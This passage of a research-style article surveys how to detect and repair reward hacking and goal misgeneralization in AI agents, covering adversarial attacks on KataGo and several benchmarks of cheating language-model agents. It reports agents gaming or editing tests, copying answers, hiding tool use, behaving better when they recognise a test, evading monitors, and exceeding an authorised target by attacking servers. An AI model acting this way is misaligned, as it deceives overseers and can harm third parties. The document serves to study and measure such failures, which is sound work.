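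Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish task, ordinary training eventually corrected the goal when 1 in 1,000 levels was a separating level. With fewer separating levels, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per step (80 minutes for 200 million steps, compared with 40), but it still took less time overall because it needed far fewer steps.

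The dish task may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's to make it more likely to learn the wrong goal. With one copy of each, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even when separating levels were rare.

#### Where it fails

The generator can't favour levels it never produces. When the training levels included no separating levels and ACCEL's changes to levels could not create any, the agents learned the wrong goal. When its changes could move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even from a starting set with no separating levels. Developers therefore need to let the generator vary the feature that produces separating levels, which they may not have thought of.

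A poor estimate of the best return causes a different failure. Outside small mazes, the program has to estimate the best return as the highest the agent has ever achieved on that level. If the mouse has never reached the moved cheese, the best known return and the estimated regret are both 0, as they are when the cheese is walled in. In the key-and-chest task, agents seldom got a high return by luck in separating levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary random training, apparently because its greater flexibility let it follow the misleading estimates further.

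Even successful methods produced some agents that reached the cheese in most, but not all, of the 122 positions tested in one maze.

### The hardest case: Go

Retraining on failures ought to work well for Go programs, because the written reward, which is mainly for winning, matches the objective, the simulator is exact and the best programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in more than 97 percent of games. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a closed ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect and then loses. People can easily learn both this cyclic attack and the defence against it.

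KataGo's developer responded by starting some of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08 percent of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The repair passed the usual test of rerunning the old failures. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games even without looking ahead, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website.

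*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others by training new attackers against each repaired program. An attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of the program and can use the copy's network to predict its replies. The table shows how often the attackers won. A visit is one step of the program's search before a move, and KataGo is already superhuman with 64 visits.

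| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
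| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different network design | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that more search also helped this version against the retrained attacker, whose win rate fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. But the gift attack exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to the training. Another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger ring, still beat the May version in more than half of their games.

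#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round of defence, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round, so forgetting was not the main problem.

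The repaired KataGo still lost to new variations of the cyclic attack. The last attacker in the series had used only 26 percent as much computing as the program it beat. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, needed less than 5 percent. It also found a cyclic attack, but it seldom won once KataGo searched more deeply. The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, but what KataGo had learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

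The remaining repair changed the network design to test whether it caused the weakness. KataGo's network processed the board in small local patches, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it was vulnerable too. They suspect the self-play training instead, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore these positions. KataGo released its own transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, found them significantly stronger. The win rates in the table come from older networks, but the earlier transformer's losses suggest that the new design alone did not remove the weakness.

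#### What this means for repairing failures

Training against any one fixed attack was effective and took little computing, so an agent's performance on the failures it trained on is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. The agent has to learn what the failures have in common, and a few hundred examples of the same pattern may teach it only that pattern. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so finding varied attacks with less computing would help most.

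The remaining weakness matters more when opponents are looking for it. Ordinary opponents rarely build these rings, so KataGo remains an excellent player against them, but an opponent looking for a weakness will build one every game. A repair that is good enough for a warehouse robot may be inadequate for a program that defends a computer network against attackers.

Later work improves the opponents used in training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the level and the opponent together, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain levels. In cooperative games, an attacker can make the team fail without revealing any weakness in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the example of a coin-collecting game in which the attacker collected no coins, so every partner scored zero. Attackers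 whose play had to make sense with some possible partner found real weaknesses, and training against them produced more robust agents.

### Testing on failures the agent hasn't practised

As with a changed reward, the tester needs failures that played no part in the repair, and it matters how they are chosen. Suppose a search finds 60 failures that fall into six groups of ten by behaviour. The tester uses eight failures from each of four groups for practice and holds out the rest. The retrained agent gets these results:

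| Failures | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Practised | 32 of 32 |
| Held out from the four practised groups | 7 of 8 |
| The two groups left out entirely | 3 of 20 |

The agent has learned to handle the four kinds of failure it practised on, but not the other two. If the tester had split all 60 at random, every group would have appeared in both training and testing, and the result would probably have looked much better. In the Go experiments, testing on extra games from the original attacker would have been misleading for the same reason.

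If the developers use the held-out failures to choose between training mixtures, they need another set for the final test.

The final test should also include a new search for attacks tuned to the retrained agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 attackers with different training settings against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5 percent against each defence. A tester who reuses only the attacks that beat the old agent may therefore miss the new agent's worst weakness.

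### When the reward is wrong in the new scenarios

All of these methods depend on the written reward being correct in the scenarios they add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this assumption and warns that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. Designers usually check a reward in the situations they expect, so they may not have checked it in the situations these methods target, which are rare in training.

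In the 5-by-5 grid with a pit reward of +20, an agent that walks to the goal as intended has a regret of 16.86 − 6.38 = 10.48, because walking into the pit gives a higher return. A regret-based generator would keep giving the agent this level until it learned to walk into the pit. The agent's regret would then be 0, and the generator would move on to other levels where the agent still behaved well. Under the intended reward, the agent's return would have fallen from 6.38 to −8.86.

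The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal return under whatever reward the program uses, even if that reward is wrong. Better training and a better generator then make the agent more reliable at doing the wrong thing. Restarting episodes from failures has the same problem. If the CoastRunners boat practises from the edge of the lagoon under its original reward, it will get better at circling.

Before training on a new scenario, the tester can check the episode with the highest known return in that scenario. If that episode fails on the performance measure, the tester should repair the reward before training. In the grid, the highest-return episode ends in a pit, so the check would catch the fault before training reinforced it. The generator keeps adding levels, so the tester should repeat the check on a sample of them during training and stop if regret falls while the performance measure gets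 worse.

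## Stress tests for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents seldom publish the rewards they train on, which are often test-suite results or another model's scores. Outside testers can therefore rarely score a failed episode with the training reward, or change that reward and retrain the agent. They mostly have to build scenarios and watch what the agent does.

A failure also has more possible causes. The agent may lack the ability, it may have read the instructions differently from the tester, or training may have given it a habit of cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an example in which the wording of the instructions mattered. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final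 output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 attempts. The model may have counted its tools as part of its ability, or the definition may have suppressed a habit of cheating. Either way, a tester should remove such ambiguities before calling a behaviour an exploit.

### Tasks with no honest solution

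One design makes the task impossible, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and altered their tests to contradict the written description. If the right answer to a test is 4, a "one-off" change makes the test expect 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5. Models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and the cheating rate is the share of tasks passed.

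The score depends on the quality of the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and an empty one against each altered test. They discarded the test if either passed, which removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They skipped this check for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems, because they had no standard solutions for it.

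GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54 percent of the conflicting ones and 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The conflicting tasks give clearer evidence of cheating, because a model might treat a single changed test as a correction to the description, but a program cannot return two different values, such as 4 and 5, for the same input without cheating.

Cheating rates also depended on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose wording and 1 percent with the strictest. On SWE-bench, the wording mattered less (66 and 54 percent). Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person made a larger difference there, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and the rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The benchmark therefore partly measures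 whether the agent has an approved alternative to cheating.

### Shortcuts that an agent could ignore

Most real tasks have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents solvable tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, in an environment where shortcuts also exist. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the right result to score correctness. A separate program checks the log of the agent's actions against fixed rules for six kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found 3 false alarms among the flagged runs and no exploits among the unflagged ones.

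Success and exploitation need separate scores because an agent can produce the correct output through an exploit. In one task, the agent had to extract records from a large log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found the answers in a nearby file and copied them in two steps. The output was correct, so the success rate alone would have missed the shortcut. When o3 could not access that file, it solved the task as intended, so it did not take the shortcut out of inability.

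Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent and o3 from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Sonnet's increase alone could be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. Rates also jumped when agents had to complete five linked steps instead of four. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave on long or difficult ones.

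Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut in the data instead. Their agents build a model that predicts values in a table, with the aim of maximising its score on a public test set. The researchers then compute the same score on a hidden set without the shortcut. The benchmark has three tasks:

- The same users (or devices, say) appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up a user's earlier values instead of predicting from the other columns.
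- The training data contains near-copies of the public test rows.
- The labels are coin flips, so an honest model can't expect more than 50 percent accuracy.

Two AI judges classified an average of 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rates on the three tasks were 82.5, 72.5 and 16.3 percent. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs where it engaged with the task, the rate was 46.8 percent.

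Some of these judgements are debatable, since looking up a user's earlier values is sensible if the finished model will serve the same users, and the basic instructions asked only for a high public score. But innocent misunderstanding probably accounts for a minority of the cases. Adding a warning against this kind of overlap to the prompt lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. In six of the seven agents, a further AI judge found signs of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method, in at least 88 percent of the runs that both earlier judges had called hacking.

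### Comparing visible success with real function

SpecBench, the set of large programming tasks described earlier, uses a third design. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where s_visible is the pass rate on the visible, single-feature tests and s_hidden the pass rate on the hidden tests that combine features.

Two examples from the benchmark show that a large gap between visible and hidden test scores can have different causes. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the highest visible score, so it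 discarded the real compiler. Another agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but could not share information. Both programs earned a high written reward and failed the intended objective, but only the first involved a deliberate trick. Across the benchmark, deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common.

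The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it poorly predicts the gap for any single task.

Zhao and colleagues also added combined-feature tests to the visible set, which amounts to repairing the reward. The resulting change in the gap is better evidence of its cause than the gap alone. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, so the agent could already do better, but the original tests did not reward it for doing so. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others, probably because the agent could not get the combinations right.

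### Telling inability from exploitation

| Design | What an agent without the ability does | What an exploiting agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Fails | Passes |
| Optional shortcut | Fails, or takes the shortcut because it has no other way | Takes the shortcut although it could do the work |
| Hidden tests | Passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones | Passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones |

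Impossible tasks best distinguish reward misspecification from insufficient training, because an agent can pass them only by cheating, and a lack of ability can't explain a pass. A fail is harder to interpret. The agent may have declined to cheat, or it may have tried and lacked the skill, so weak models can look honest.

An impossible task also can't show whether an agent cheats on work it could have done. A tester can check this by running an optional-shortcut task twice, with and without the shortcut, as happened with o3 and the log file. A gap between visible and hidden tests is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence unless someone reads the programs or changes the visible tests.

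### The gridworlds, rewritten for language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, from June 2026, converts the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text. The visible reward and the hidden score work as before, but episodes last at most 50 steps. The prompt gives the model the grid, its own symbol and the four moves, without describing the goal or the reward. These are some of the average results for models with no training on the grids:

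| Environment | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the absent supervisor grid, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The visible reward penalises crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalises it. All four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

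The study goes beyond its evidence in treating these gaps as specification gaming, because a model that has not been told about a reward may simply be heading for what looks like the goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, but its visible reward was also low. This doesn't fit the usual pattern of specification gaming and suggests that the model understood the task poorly.

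Instructions explain some of the failures. When told to complete laps, Qwen3-235B-Instruct raised its hidden score in the boat race from −9.1 to 22.0. The "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before each move, reached 48.4 without being told. Ability also matters. In one episode on a grid where the lava had moved, GPT-5-mini lost track of its column and walked into the lava while reasoning that it was below the gap.

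Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned its hidden score of 41.3 in the interruptibility grid by accident. One tile in the grid may shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent avoids resisting shutdown. The model mistook the tile for an object to collect, walked onto it and, once shut down, concluded that it had picked the object up. A tester who read only the scores would have concluded that the model accepted human control. Reading a few successful episodes, as well as failures, helps guard against this mistake.

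#### Reinforcement learning on the visible reward

The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models on four of the grids. The models had 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that receive more reward than the group's average.

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in every environment. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in the absent supervisor grid in two of its three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model earned a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, both models settled into stepping back and forth, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

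Training created a gap that the untrained models did not have. The study also states that training failed to improve hidden performance, but its figures contradict this. The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score in the absent supervisor grid was −62.5 before training. The model got much better at reaching the goal, but it learned to take the wrong route.

The researchers attribute the exploit to failed exploration. They argue that a language model can read the grid and immediately find a decent source of reward, GRPO reinforces that behavior, and the model never tries the safe route. They tested several remedies based on this explanation. Neither crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes nor giving the model a longer memory of past moves changed anything. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A bonus for varied output had almost no effect when small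 and made the model incoherent when large.

#### Two faults in one explanation

That explanation mixes up reward misspecification and insufficient training. In the boat race, exploration can't be the main problem. Stepping back and forth earned a visible reward of about 22, while the Qwen model that sailed proper laps earned 24.1. A model that discovered laps would have gained only about 2 points, so it would have had little incentive to prefer them.

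The absent supervisor grid has some reward misspecification and some insufficient training, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose the shortcut returns 44 before any penalty, the safe route returns 42, the penalty for the forbidden tile is 30, and a supervisor is present in half the episodes.

| Policy | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | 29 | 14 |
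| Takes it only when unsupervised | 43 | 28 |
| Never takes it | 42 | 42 |

An agent that always takes the shortcut scores 28 points below the best hidden score. Better exploration would teach it to avoid the shortcut while supervised, which would recover 14 of those points. The other 14 are lost to reward misspecification, because the visible reward is highest for an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised. The 7-billion-parameter model's results resemble those of an agent that always takes the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model's results are closer to those of an agent that takes it only when unsupervised, though this model's run ended before training had converged.

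Failed exploration explains the results in a third grid, Island Navigation, much better, because its visible reward and hidden score are identical. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode with a smaller penalty than wandering. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. In the fourth grid, where the lava moves, training worked at every model size.

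None of the remedies changed the reward or showed the models the safe route. A more direct test would begin training with demonstrations of safe routes and laps, similar to starting the CoastRunners boat near the finish. If the model still returns to the shortcut, the reward is the cause.

### Rewarding misbehaviour on purpose

When researchers choose the reward, they can check what a model learns from it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including "never game an evaluation" and "avoid harm". They added a preference for certain cheeses, which made it easy to measure how well the training had worked. They then trained the model with rewards for breaking the rules.

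One reward, from coding environments that agents could game, raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks from 3 to 38 percent. The rule-trained models learned to cheat as well, and mixing in rewards for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. But on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments, the rule-trained models still cheated less than the original model did after the same training. A tester who tried only the writing tasks would have underestimated how much the models had learned to cheat from the coding rewards.

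The other reward reinforced answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of these requests, up from 8 percent before training, while the rule-trained models did so for 60 percent. By step 120, the original and rule-trained models gave harmful answers at similar rates.

Changes in the rule-trained models' reasoning make diagnosis harder. An argument that the rules did not apply to the request appeared in 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent of the original model's. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating on coding tasks. An agent's explanation of its behavior is therefore poor evidence of what caused it.

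### Hardening the environment

Thaman also tested an environment hardened to make the shortcuts more difficult to use. It restricted which files the agent could read, protected the grading process, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure, cutting exploits by 41.5 percent. Restricting file access cut them by 36.9 percent. The 6.5 percent baseline is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 models' individual rates, so this comparison may have used a different mix of tasks.

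The success rate dropped by 0.4 points, but it would have dropped by 5.7 if every prevented exploit had turned a success into a failure. Most of the exploiting agents therefore either could complete the task without the exploit or had not produced a correct result with it.

Hardening can also hinder legitimate work. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores, but it prevents only cheating that relies on editing them.

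Hardening a training environment stops an exploit from earning reward, while hardening a test limits what an agent can do there without changing what it has learned. Anthropic reports that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. It has not given before-and-after figures showing how much these repairs help.

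Developers do publish some results from their own tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these hacking rates on impossible tasks:

| Task | Model | No warning | Warned not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
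| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better throughout, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks after a warning.

After its agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Hoang's chess games support that caution, since Astra used the engine every time until someone explained what the instruction meant.

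### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test environment saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The study was a few days' work and covered a single environment, and the added line may have acted partly as an instruction to behave well.

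Repeating a scenario with and without such a line is still a useful check. A large difference means that the agent's good results may not carry over to real work. Finding no difference doesn't prove that they will, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

Researchers can also detect awareness of being tested by examining a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that such awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the other test results for the model's awareness of being tested.

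Even when an agent behaves the same in tests and in use, its behavior does not show which reward shaped it. The best public comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from worked examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of Thaman's runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the difference, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, and the runs do not identify a particular reward as the cause.

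Suppose an outsider finds that a coding agent edits tests to make them pass. A training environment may have rewarded this, the agent may be copying habits from the text it learned from, or the instructions may have left it no other way to finish. The outsider can test the last possibility by letting the agent stop without finishing the task. To check the first, someone has to search the training records for episodes in which editing tests earned reward, and usually only the developer has those records.
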